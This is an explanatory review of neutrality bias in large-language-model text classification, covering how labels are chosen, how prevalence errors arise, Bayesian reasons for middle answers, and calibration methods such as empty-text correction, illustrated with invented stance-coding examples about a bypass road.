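# Neutrality bias in language-model classification: causes, evidence and the use of category descriptions

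## How a language model assigns a category, and what neutrality bias is

Neutrality bias is the tendency of a classifier to give neutral, middle, catch-all or most-common answers more often than the items warrant. The classifiers discussed here are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers use them to code the stance of social media posts, sort sentences by topic and score items on rating scales, work that used to require human coders or a model trained for the task. Researchers usually then tally the labels, for example to estimate the share of posts that oppose a policy. If the model answers "neutral" too often, its errors skew the estimate in one direction.

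The term "neutrality bias" goes back to *The Russia–Ukraine War in Chinese Social Media* (2024), in which Richard Rogers and Xiaoke Zhang reported "a bias toward neutrality" in the automated coding of posts about the war. *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) describes it as a model's tendency to label posts neutral when experts read them as taking a side.

### From prompt to label

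The procedure starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, divides an annotation prompt into context, question and constraints on the form of the answer. He advises researchers to list the answer options, which are the categories or scale points from which the model must choose, one per line. The instructions for a simple task can fit in two or three sentences, but a harder task may need a codebook, the full set of category descriptions and coding rules.

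In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) used a large codebook of this kind. They had eight models assign sentences from election manifestos to one of 56 policy codes from the Comparative Manifesto Project, a long-running effort in which trained people code party programmes. The prompt listed the titles of all 56 codes, gave decision rules and eight short examples, and allowed the code 000 for a statement without political content. It ended with the sentence to be coded.

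A worked example is a text shown with its correct label. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains some. Neither kind of prompt changes the model, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on labelled texts.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Some rule must then pick a token. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of the most common, greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Where a label consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities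 of its parts, each computed with the earlier parts already in place:

p(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is classifying this post about a planned bypass road: "Ten years of lorries through the village, and now this." It gives "neutral" a probability of 0.41, "against" 0.38 and "for" 0.15, with the remaining 0.06 spread over words that are not on the list. Greedy decoding returns "neutral", the most probable option. Some software also constrains the output. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes a version that sets the probability of every continuation outside the permitted pattern to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum. Here that sum is 0.94, so the three options rise to about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and "neutral" remains the most probable.

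For a second post, "The council votes on the bypass on Tuesday", "neutral" has a probability of 0.97. Both posts enter the data as "neutral", although for the first one that label was barely more probable than another. The label alone doesn't show this difference, but a researcher with access to the token probabilities can recover it by logging them when the model generates the label, a method that *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) describes.

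Annotators usually set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero or close to it. Li and Fang raised it from 0 to 0.7 in six comparisons. Accuracy changed by at most 0.92 percentage points, but between 24% and 36% of the labels changed. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, some of these changes come from the reasoning, since the label then depends on it as well as on the text. But 35% of labels also changed for Mistral Small 4, which was run without reasoning. This suggests that many labels are decided by narrow margins like the one in the lorry example.

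In the last step, a program extracts the label from the model's answer. Li and Fang's program took the first three-digit number and accepted it only if it was a valid code. It kept malformed and blocked answers in the data as invalid and never changed them to 000.

### Reference labels and prevalence

Researchers check whether a model answers "neutral" too often by comparing its answers with reference labels, the categories that human coders assigned to the same texts, which they treat as correct. The prevalence of a category is the share of texts in a collection that belong to it. Each category has a reference prevalence, calculated from the coders' labels, and a predicted prevalence, calculated from the model's answers.

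Reference labels can also be wrong. In Li and Fang's data, coders had given conflicting codes to 161 groups of identical sentences, each group from a single manifesto. They also recomputed the results of older tests in which trained coders coded practice excerpts. The coders matched the master coding on 47% of the units in a British excerpt and 60% in one from New Zealand. In practice, therefore, "more often than the items warrant" means more often than a particular group of coders judged right.

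### Four defaults under one name

The definition covers four kinds of fallback answer, which often coincide and need not.

A residual category is an option defined by what is absent, such as "neutral", "none", "other" or code 000 in the manifesto task. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned 000 to 31% of the sentences that coders had labelled 305, political authority, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned it to 39%. However, Li and Fang had removed every sentence whose reference label was 000, so any use of that code counted as an error, and the models had no chance to make the opposite error of giving another code to a sentence that belonged in 000. Their sample therefore cannot show whether the models would assign 000 too often across a whole manifesto.

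The midpoint is the middle option of an ordered scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models used as raters squeezed their scores towards the centre. An accompanying symptom is endpoint avoidance, which means giving too few scores at the very bottom and top. An average that is too low or too high is a different fault from neutrality bias. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared model ratings of videos with human ones and found both faults. Qwen's predictions showed neutrality bias, clustering near the midpoint, while Gemini's were shifted downwards, with a mean of 2.66 against 3.51 for the human raters.

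Where categories form a hierarchy, a model can default to the broadest option. "Animal" is a true answer for a picture of a dog, so *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) scores such answers as "generic", separately from wrong answers and abstentions. In the manifesto task, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite assigned 34% of the sentences on economic growth to "Economic Goals", the code for unspecified economic aims. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, found that most kinds of error fell after they trained models on the full list of diagnosis codes. However, codes at the wrong level of detail became more frequent in some cases, because the models attempted specific codes where they had previously defaulted to broader ones.

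The most common option, meaning the category with the highest prevalence, is often also the residual category. It is then hard to tell whether a model favours the category because it is common or because it is residual. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) had models sort passages from peer reviews by whether they showed positive bias, negative bias or no bias based on the language a paper studied. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed biased passages more often than it flagged unbiased ones. "No bias" was both the residual category and the most common one, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

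Suppose human coders read 100 posts about the bypass road and find 60 against, 25 neutral and 15 for. A model that defaults to the most common answer will label too many posts "against" and overstate the opposition. A model that defaults to the residual category will label too many "neutral", moving away from the majority answer and understating the opposition. This second pattern appeared in Rogers and Zhang's study, where experts labelled most of the posts pro-Russian and the models labelled most of them neutral. The midpoint can also differ from the residual category. They coincide on a scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for", but on a scale from 0 to 4 for how strongly a post objects, the midpoint means moderate objection and 0 means no objection.

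### A worked confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts, for each reference label, which labels the model gave. Here is an invented one for the 100 posts.

| Reference label | Model: against | Model: neutral | Model: for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 46 | 14 | 0 | 60 |
| Neutral | 1 | 24 | 0 | 25 |
| For | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 47 | 43 | 10 | 100 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal, add up to 46 + 24 + 10 = 80, an accuracy of 80%, which many projects would accept. Each row gives the error rate for one class. The model got 14 of the 60 opposing posts wrong (23%), 5 of the 15 supporting posts (33%) and only 1 of the 25 neutral posts (4%). In 19 of its 20 errors, it labelled an opposing or supporting post as neutral.

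The prevalence error is the predicted share minus the reference share, and can be calculated from the column totals. The predicted share of "neutral" is 43% instead of 25%, an error of +18 percentage points. "Against" is 13 points too low and "for" is 5 too low. Anyone who published these totals would report that fewer than half of the posts oppose the road, although the coders found that a clear majority do.

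Two rates per category link the individual mistakes to the totals. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, defines them for harmful content, but they work for any category. The miss rate is the share of the category's own items that the model labels as something else. The false alarm rate is the share of all other items that the model wrongly puts into the category. If p is the reference prevalence, then

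prevalence error = false alarm rate × (1 − p) − miss rate × p

For "neutral", the false alarm rate is 19 out of 75 and the miss rate is 1 out of 25, so the formula gives 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18, the 18 points found above. Because the formula subtracts one kind of mistake from the other, a model can have a prevalence error of zero and still make many mistakes of both kinds. One model in Kotte's audit matched the reference share of hate speech exactly but missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets.

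Accuracy is a poor way to detect one-sided error because it counts every mistake equally, whatever its direction. It also overstates a model's performance when one category is large. In Törnberg's extreme example, one category holds 90% of the items, so a model that always chooses it scores 90%. In the bypass example, always choosing the largest category would score 60%. More careful scores do not entirely solve the problem. *F1*, a common alternative, combines the share of a category's items that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that category that are correct. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a test of models on texts about homelessness, found prevalence gaps of 10 to 60 percentage points even though the F1 scores looked moderate. Every model in that test overused the label for opposition to local shelters, so the distortion was towards a strong stance.

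### What does not count as neutrality bias

Errors that fall evenly in all directions are not neutrality bias. A second model might also get 80 of the 100 posts right, but move five posts from "against" to "neutral" and five the other way, three each way between "against" and "for", and two each way between "neutral" and "for". Its totals would be 60, 25 and 15, the same as the coders' totals.

Errors are even in this sense when equal numbers go each way. Equal error rates have a different effect. A model that mislabels a fifth of every category and splits the mistakes equally between the other two will, on average, label 52 posts "against", 27.5 "neutral" and 20.5 "for". The neutral total rises by 2.5 points without any pull towards "neutral", because a large category loses more posts to errors than a small one. A modest surplus of neutral labels is therefore weak evidence of such a pull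 until one checks where the errors go. Here, 7.5 of the 20 errors would land in the neutral column, compared with 19 in the matrix above.

Errors that run mostly in one direction between two definite categories are a different kind of bias from neutrality bias. In Li and Fang's comparison, the most frequent confusion for all eight models was labelling sentences against economic growth as environmental protection. GPT-5.6 Sol mislabelled 61% of these sentences this way, and the weaker GPT-5.4-nano 51%. These errors are not neutrality bias, because environmental protection is a substantive policy position.

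Refusals should be counted separately from "neutral" labels, because "neutral" is a claim about the text and a refusal assigns no category. Counting refusals as "neutral" overstates how often the model chose that label. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had models infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only 50.5% of voters; it refused outright for 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. It was right on 89.3% of the voters it labeled, or 45.1% of all voters. Missing labels can also seriously distort results. In this study, they were disproportionately common among older Black voters, which helped inflate an estimated age gap.

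Finally, some texts are neutral, and a model that labels them so is correct. But the same label is often also used when the classifier is undecided, with its probabilities spread over several options. Some instructions combine the two uses deliberately. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer "Neutral" when the sentiment of a Bengali social media comment was unclear, and "Other" when its topic was unclear. Human coders following the same instructions labelled 316 of 500 comments "Neutral", while ChatGPT labelled 446 that way, Gemini 460 and Grok 470. These totals don't show how many comments each model classified as neutral and how many as unclear. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' extra "Neutral" labels to the instructions. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's results, since it used "Neutral" only 173 times under the same rule, far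 less often than the humans did.

Törnberg advises giving uncertainty its own option so that "neutral" can keep its proper meaning, but models may not use that option. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, as judges and found that they rarely chose an explicit "uncertain" even on ambiguous cases. A model that never chose "uncertain" may therefore still have been unsure of its neutral labels.

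## Why the middle or the most common answer can be the best guess

A classifier has to return a label even when the text gives little evidence for any label. The neutral or most common label may then be the most likely to be right, or the least harmful if wrong, depending on how common each label is and how much each kind of error counts.

### Prior and likelihood

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a label once the text is known:

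P(label | text) ∝ P(label) × P(text | label)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(label) is the prior, the probability of the label before anyone reads the text. P(text | label) is the likelihood, which measures how well the text fits the label. Multiplying the two for each label and dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose the priors are 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.25 each for "for" and "against". If a post fits all three labels equally well, "neutral" is the most probable label. "Against" becomes more probable than "neutral" only when the post fits it more than twice as well. If a post fits "against" 1.5 times as well as "neutral", and "for" half as well, multiplying each prior by the fit gives 0.5 for "neutral", 0.375 for "against" and 0.125 for "for". "Neutral" is still the best guess, although the wording leans towards opposition.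 If the post instead fits "against" three times as well as "neutral", the probability of "against" rises to about 55% and it becomes the best guess.

A post's vagueness can be evidence that it is neutral. Neutral posts presumably lack any praise or complaint more often than opposing posts do, so the likelihood may favour "neutral" as well.

However, a default answer is a good guess only if the prior behind it is accurate. Of the 100 posts about the bypass road, coders labelled 60 "against". The best guess for an uninformative post from that collection is therefore "against", and a model that falls back on "neutral" is using the wrong prior. A model that labels one post at a time usually has no information about the mix of labels in the collection, so its prior comes from its training and the prompt.

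### How the penalty for errors selects the answer

The best answer depends on the penalty for being wrong as well as on the probability of each option. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best answer under several penalties. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, the best answer is the most probable option. If the penalty is the distance from the correct score (absolute error), it is the median, the point at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. If the penalty is the square of that distance (squared error), it is the mean.

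The three can differ widely. For example, a model rating a text on a five-point scale might assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.35 to the scores 1 to 5.

| Answer | Chance of a miss | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 6.4 |

The most probable answer is 5, but there is a 30% chance that the correct score is 1, which would put that answer four points off. An answer of 3 is right only 15% of the time, but it is never more than two points off and has the lowest expected absolute error. The mean is 3.1, so 3 is also the whole-number answer with the lowest expected squared error.

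The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the answer by one point brings it one point closer to every higher score and takes it one point further from all the others. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the current answer. Here 60% lies above 2, so moving from 2 to 3 reduces the error, but only 45% lies above 3, so moving to 4 would increase it.

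The same reasoning applies to stance labels if confusing "for" with "against" counts as an error of 2 and confusing either with "neutral" counts as an error of 1. "Against" is then a better answer than "neutral" only if its probability exceeds one half. With probabilities of 0.45 for "against", 0.15 for "neutral" and 0.40 for "for", "neutral" is the best answer even though it is the least probable label. Its expected error is 0.85, compared with 0.95 for "against".

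Language models do not normally choose their answers this way. Lukasik and colleagues point out that greedy decoding takes the most probable option regardless of how errors are penalised. In the five-point case, it would return 5. A model that returns 3 under greedy decoding must have given 3 the highest probability. Minimising distance can explain that answer only if training has led the model to give cautious answers a higher probability.

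Researchers can calculate the median or mean from a model's answers themselves. Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Google's PaLM-2 models for each of 1,500 Amazon reviews and used the median as the predicted star rating. Compared with greedy decoding, this reduced the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The gain shrank partly because larger models sometimes concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which leaves less room for the median to differ from the greedy answer. *TRACT* (2025), which presents a training method for automated judges, adds that taking the mean may still leave large errors if the model was trained with the usual loss.

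*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found a larger effect when four models judged pairs of responses. Using the mean of the model's probabilities matched human preferences better than using the most probable judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one test on a scale from 1 to 9, the most probable scores of Llama-3.1-8B were tied for 35% of the pairs. For those pairs, the mean scores picked the preferred response 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's probabilities therefore contained a preference that its most probable scores did not show, much as the label "neutral" hid the close call in the lorry example.

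### Good single guesses and wrong totals

Suppose 100 posts are all equally unclear, and each has a 60% chance of being neutral, 25% of being against and 15% of being for. If all mistakes count equally, the best label for each post is "neutral". This gets about 60 posts right, and no other rule is expected to do better. But it also produces a count of 100 neutral posts when about 40 are not neutral. The mistakes don't cancel out because every one of them adds to the neutral count.

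A researcher could instead draw each label at random according to its probability. On average, the totals would be 60, 25 and 15, but only 44.5 labels would be correct (100 × (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²)). Adding up the probabilities gives the same totals without assigning any labels. Both approaches require calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels with a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time.

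On a scale, the damage depends on which summary a researcher needs. If 100 texts all had the five-point probabilities above, answering 3 every time would give an average of 3.0, close enough to the expected 3.1 for someone who needs only the average. But it would leave both endpoints empty, although about 65 of the texts belong there, so someone counting the most severe cases would find none. Endpoint avoidance can thus be a by-product of keeping each individual error small.

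Many projects nevertheless treat single answers as correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines for automated judging either treat the model's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts, without modelling how often the judge errs.

### Douven's account of human raters

People also avoid the ends of rating scales. Igor Douven (2018), in *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency*, explains this without attributing it to carelessness. A Likert scale is an ordered set of answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Douven proposes that a respondent has a spread of probabilities over the answers and has to reduce it to one answer. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, a study of how listeners hear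 repeated speech, summarises his argument as saying that an extreme answer requires strong internal evidence, which an ambiguous stimulus or low confidence can weaken. A middle answer may then be a reasonable report of moderate evidence.

The limits of the scale contribute to this. A rater who leans towards 5 can only be unsure about lower scores, because there is no 6. If the probabilities are 0.45 for 5, 0.35 for 4 and 0.20 for 3, the median is 4 and the mean is 4.25, although 5 is the most probable score.

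Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, used a Bayesian model to predict that less confident judgments are pulled more strongly towards the centre. But uncertainty may not be the only cause. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people who reported their beliefs about a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, understated its spread even when the experimenters had described the distribution to them. Misunderstanding did not explain the result. Crosetto and colleagues suggest an intrinsic tendency to report values near the centre, which would be a habit of answering rather than a best guess.

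It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. A model also has probabilities over the answer options and has to return one of them, but prompts seldom state how errors will count, and greedy decoding does not factor in the distance between scores. Douven's account can show which answer would be rational given certain probabilities and a certain penalty, but not whether a model computes its answer that way.

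Even models' stated beliefs do not fully follow Bayes' rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used the priors and likelihoods that GPT-4o and a Claude model reported to calculate the final probabilities Bayes' rule implies, then compared these with the final probabilities the models gave. Both models' final probabilities were consistently too low, though their errors were closer to zero and less spread out than those of human participants.

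### Does the pull grow with uncertainty?

If neutral and middle answers are best guesses under uncertainty, they should become more frequent on harder items and less frequent when the model gets more evidence. The most direct work on the effect of evidence comes from Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. They had nine models estimate quantities such as the ratio between the lengths of two lines, and described the answers with a weighted average:

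estimate = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × observed value

The weight w on the prior mean should rise when the observation becomes less reliable. With a prior mean of 0.5 and an observed ratio of 0.9, a weight of 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.7. Ma and colleagues made five changes that should increase w: two kinds of blurring, two kinds of hint in the prompt and a longer record of earlier trials. For each change, a model scored +1 if w rose or stayed the same, −1 if w fell, and 0 if the model almost ignored the observation.

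The total was positive in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task. It ranged from −2.0, for Qwen2.5 VL on line ratios, to the maximum of 5.0, which GPT-5 Mini reached on two tasks. The support is weaker than these totals suggest, because an unchanged weight counted in favour of the hypothesis and one of the hints told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer". The totals also do not isolate the effect of blurring, and Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural, with no claim about the mechanism. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* found that evidence in the form of scored examples weakened the pull to the centre in rating tasks but did not remove it.

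It is difficult to tell which items are hard for a model. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, asked each yes-or-no question ten times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. Earlier messages had more influence when entropy was higher, with an effect size of 0.15 on questions with unanimous answers and 0.36 on the most uncertain ones. This fits the idea that a model with weak evidence relies more on other influences, but the questions had no neutral option. The models also gave unanimous answers on 79% of the items that the author had coded as ambiguous.

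How hard people find an item is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain a model is about it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) likewise found only a weak correlation between which summaries were unusually hard for people to rate and which were hard for models.

When models label emotions, hard texts do not always lead to neutral answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments. Many of the comments were difficult, since no two annotators had chosen the same label for a quarter of them. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B used "neutral" 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people did, and overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 points. Only Qwen3-8B overused "neutral", by 16 points. The entropy of the models' answers correlated weakly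 with human disagreement (0.20 to 0.24). These results can fit Bayes' rule, since an uncertain model with a high prior for "disapproval" would fall back on that label, but then uncertainty alone does not predict neutrality.

Older evidence on midpoints is no stronger. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared survey answers on scales with an odd number of options, which have a midpoint, and scales with an even number. How much the answers changed between the two was barely related to the model's uncertainty, with correlations of −0.19 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and −0.03 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

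Neutral answers sometimes become more common as uncertainty rises because a programmer wrote a rule to produce them. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (2025) describes a classifier for central-bank statements with a strategy that returns "neutral" whenever measured uncertainty is high, as a substitute for abstaining. Results produced by such a rule are not evidence of a model's own tendency to answer "neutral".

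A direct test would sort texts by the model's uncertainty and compare the predicted and reference shares of "neutral" at each level. One suitable measure of uncertainty is the gap between the log probabilities of the two leading labels, which Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) used in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*. This gap is 0.08 for the lorry post, with 0.41 for "neutral" and 0.38 for "against", and at least 3.4 for the post about the council vote. In one stance task, a version of this measure that combined several models placed about half of all wrong labels among the least confident 20%. Farr and colleagues did not break the errors down by label, so their results do not show whether the mistakes lean towards "neutral".

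## How label words, prompt examples and safety training tilt the answer

The label prior is how strongly a model favours an option before it takes the text into account. A high label prior for "neutral" can come from the word itself, the worked examples in the prompt, how much the category covers, or training that teaches the model not to take sides. Researchers have measured the effects of words and examples directly, but the evidence on safety training is mostly indirect.

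### Label words and worked examples

In an early study, *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) examined why the accuracy of few-shot prompts was so unstable. They tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, along with the older GPT-2. When they gave the smallest GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and changed only their order, its accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases.

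Majority-label bias is a tendency to choose the label that appears most often among the prompt's examples. In a fact-completion task, half of the smallest model's answers repeated one of the four example answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct in only a quarter of cases. When the same model sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's label.

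Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt, sometimes even when another label appears more often. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that are frequent in its training text. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it.

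With a model like these, ending the prompt for the bypass posts on a neutral example could raise the neutral count regardless of the posts' content. Later models seem less sensitive to the mix of examples. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On the 197 tasks with two labels, they tested three models, each among the smaller in its family, with prompts whose eight examples ranged from an even split to all having the same label. Bias hardly rose until one label had only one example or none. A moderate surplus of neutral examples is therefore unlikely to explain a large neutrality bias, although tasks with three or more labels might behave differently.

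The frequency of label words also explains less than the early results suggested. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines cases in which a model settles on one label regardless of the text, mainly in diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In roughly three quarters of cases, the model settled on the label it already favoured before it was given any examples. But where one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the model settled on the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. Examples sometimes reversed the initial preference. Llama 3, for instance, leaned towards "wet" at first but settled on "dry" once it was given examples. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's label prior directly rather than infer it from word frequency.

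*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that label length is another source of bias. Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below one, so longer labels tend to have lower probabilities. If "neutral" is one token with a probability of 0.30, it beats a two-token label whose tokens each have a probability of 0.50, because their product is 0.25. One way to adjust for length is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the longer label 0.50 and reverses the result. On a scale where the middle option is a single word and the others are phrases, length alone could favour the middle. Length is not the whole explanation, however, since the diffusion-model study found the same collapse with label words of equal length.

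### Correcting with an empty text

Zhao and colleagues measured the label prior by replacing the text with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. With one positive and one negative film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They reasoned that an unbiased model would give it 50%, and proposed dividing each label's probability by the one it receives for the empty text:

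corrected score = P(label | text) ÷ P(label | empty text)

The label with the highest corrected score wins. In terms of Bayes' rule, the division is meant to remove the prior and leave a measure of how well the text fits each label. The table below shows an invented example for a post about the bypass road, with the scores in the last column rescaled to add up to one.

| Label | Empty text | Post | Post ÷ empty text | Rescaled |
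|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| For | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Against | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.45 |

Before the correction, the answer is "neutral". But "against" is more probable for the post than for the empty text, while "neutral" and "for" are less probable, so the answer after the division is "against".

The correction needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, and it sometimes improved accuracy greatly. On news topics, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, because the choice of empty text affected the result. In one comparison on news topics, accuracy was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the empty text and 66.5% with the average of the three. The method remains a standard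 baseline, used for example in *RBCorr* (2026), a newer correction that also uses log probabilities.

Only one of the six classification tasks in the original tests had a neutral option. In that task, the model decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The largest model's accuracy with no examples rose from 30.4% to 48.2%, but the smallest model's accuracy with one example fell from 33.8% to 33.0%. These figures do not show whether the share of "neutral" answers moved closer to the reference share.

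### When "neutral" is the right answer to an empty text

The correction assumes that an unbiased model would give each label equal probability when the text is "N/A". This assumption is reasonable for "positive" and "negative", but *LAMPO* (2024) objects that a label such as "neutral" or "non-hate" should receive more than an equal share. An empty text takes no side, so a careful reader who had to label it would choose "neutral".

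The resulting error can be large. An unbiased model might give an empty text 0.80 for "neutral" and 0.10 each for "for" and "against". For a mildly worded post, it might give "neutral" 0.60, "against" 0.30 and "for" 0.10. Dividing these by the empty-text values gives 0.75, 3.0 and 1.0, so the corrected answer is "against", although the model had rightly judged "neutral" twice as probable. With these empty-text values, "neutral" can win only if it is more than eight times as probable as each alternative. A lower neutral count after the correction therefore does not prove that the correction worked. Similarly, the 0.50 for "neutral" in the earlier table could reflect a bias, a correct reading of an empty text or both.

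Empty inputs can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer.

Several methods replace the empty text with something closer to real data. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) draws random words from the texts to be classified to make strings of average length, then averages the model's probabilities over several such strings. The strings reflect the task's vocabulary, but like the empty text they express no stance, so the objection in *LAMPO* still applies. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) averages over real texts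 without labels. That average reflects the true share of each category as well as the model's bias. If 60% of the posts are neutral, a high average for "neutral" is mostly correct, and dividing by it would penalise the right answer.

Texts with reference labels avoid this problem. Reif and Schwartz average the model's probabilities separately for the texts in each reference category and then take the mean of those averages, so that every category counts equally however common it is. With three labels, a perfect and fully confident classifier would average one third for each. They define a bias score as half the summed distance from that even split:

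bias score = ½ × Σ | average probability of a label − 1 ÷ number of labels |

Averages of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 would give a score of 0.17. The models in the study scored up to about 0.25 without examples and, at best, about 0.05 with enough examples.

Reif and Schwartz's second measure divides the spread of the individual categories' accuracies around overall accuracy by overall accuracy. The confusion matrix for the 100 bypass posts gives 0.15. All the models that Reif and Schwartz tested averaged 0.6 or more with two examples or none, and about 0.4 with eight, so on many tasks the models did well on some labels and badly on others. However, neither measure shows which label a model favours, so a model that overuses "against" can score the same as one that overuses "neutral".

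In this larger comparison, the empty-text correction brought little or no gain in accuracy and made bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and are what most annotators now use. Reif and Schwartz suspect that strings like "N/A" are too unlike the inputs on which such models were tuned. Their alternative uses the labelled examples already in the prompt. It removes each example in turn, has the model label that text with the help of the others, and uses the averaged probabilities for the division. With 8 or 16 examples, this outperformed both the empty text and the random words on accuracy and on both bias measures, though considerable bias remained.

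All these corrections need the label probabilities, but many commercial services return only the answer. A researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, which multiplies the cost. Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose another problem, because an empty text gives them nothing to reason about.

Using the same three divisors for every post may also be too crude, because they cannot correct errors that run in different directions. In stance labelling, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to read cheerful texts as support and angry ones as opposition, whatever position the writer took on the topic. The models' errors also varied with the person or issue under discussion. Instructions to disregard sentiment had mixed effects. On one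 set of tweets, a measure of sentiment-related bias, where lower is better, rose from 17.8 to 19.2 for Llama 2 and fell from 27.1 to 23.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why residual categories collect doubt

A text must express support or opposition to be labelled "for" or "against", whereas a residual category such as "neutral" accepts any text that fits neither, so doubt about the other labels favours it. Stance prompts often explicitly define "neutral" this way. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) uses it for texts that show no discernible stance, are unrelated to the target, merely report information or are too ambiguous to label.

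A label defined by four alternatives can be the most probable answer even when none of the alternatives is likely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to a post opposing a bypass and 0.15 to the post supporting it. The remaining 0.50 is split among no stance (0.15), an unrelated post (0.10), a mere report (0.10) and a post too ambiguous to judge (0.15). "Against" is more than twice as probable as any of these four readings, but "neutral" covers them all, so its total of 0.50 is the highest.

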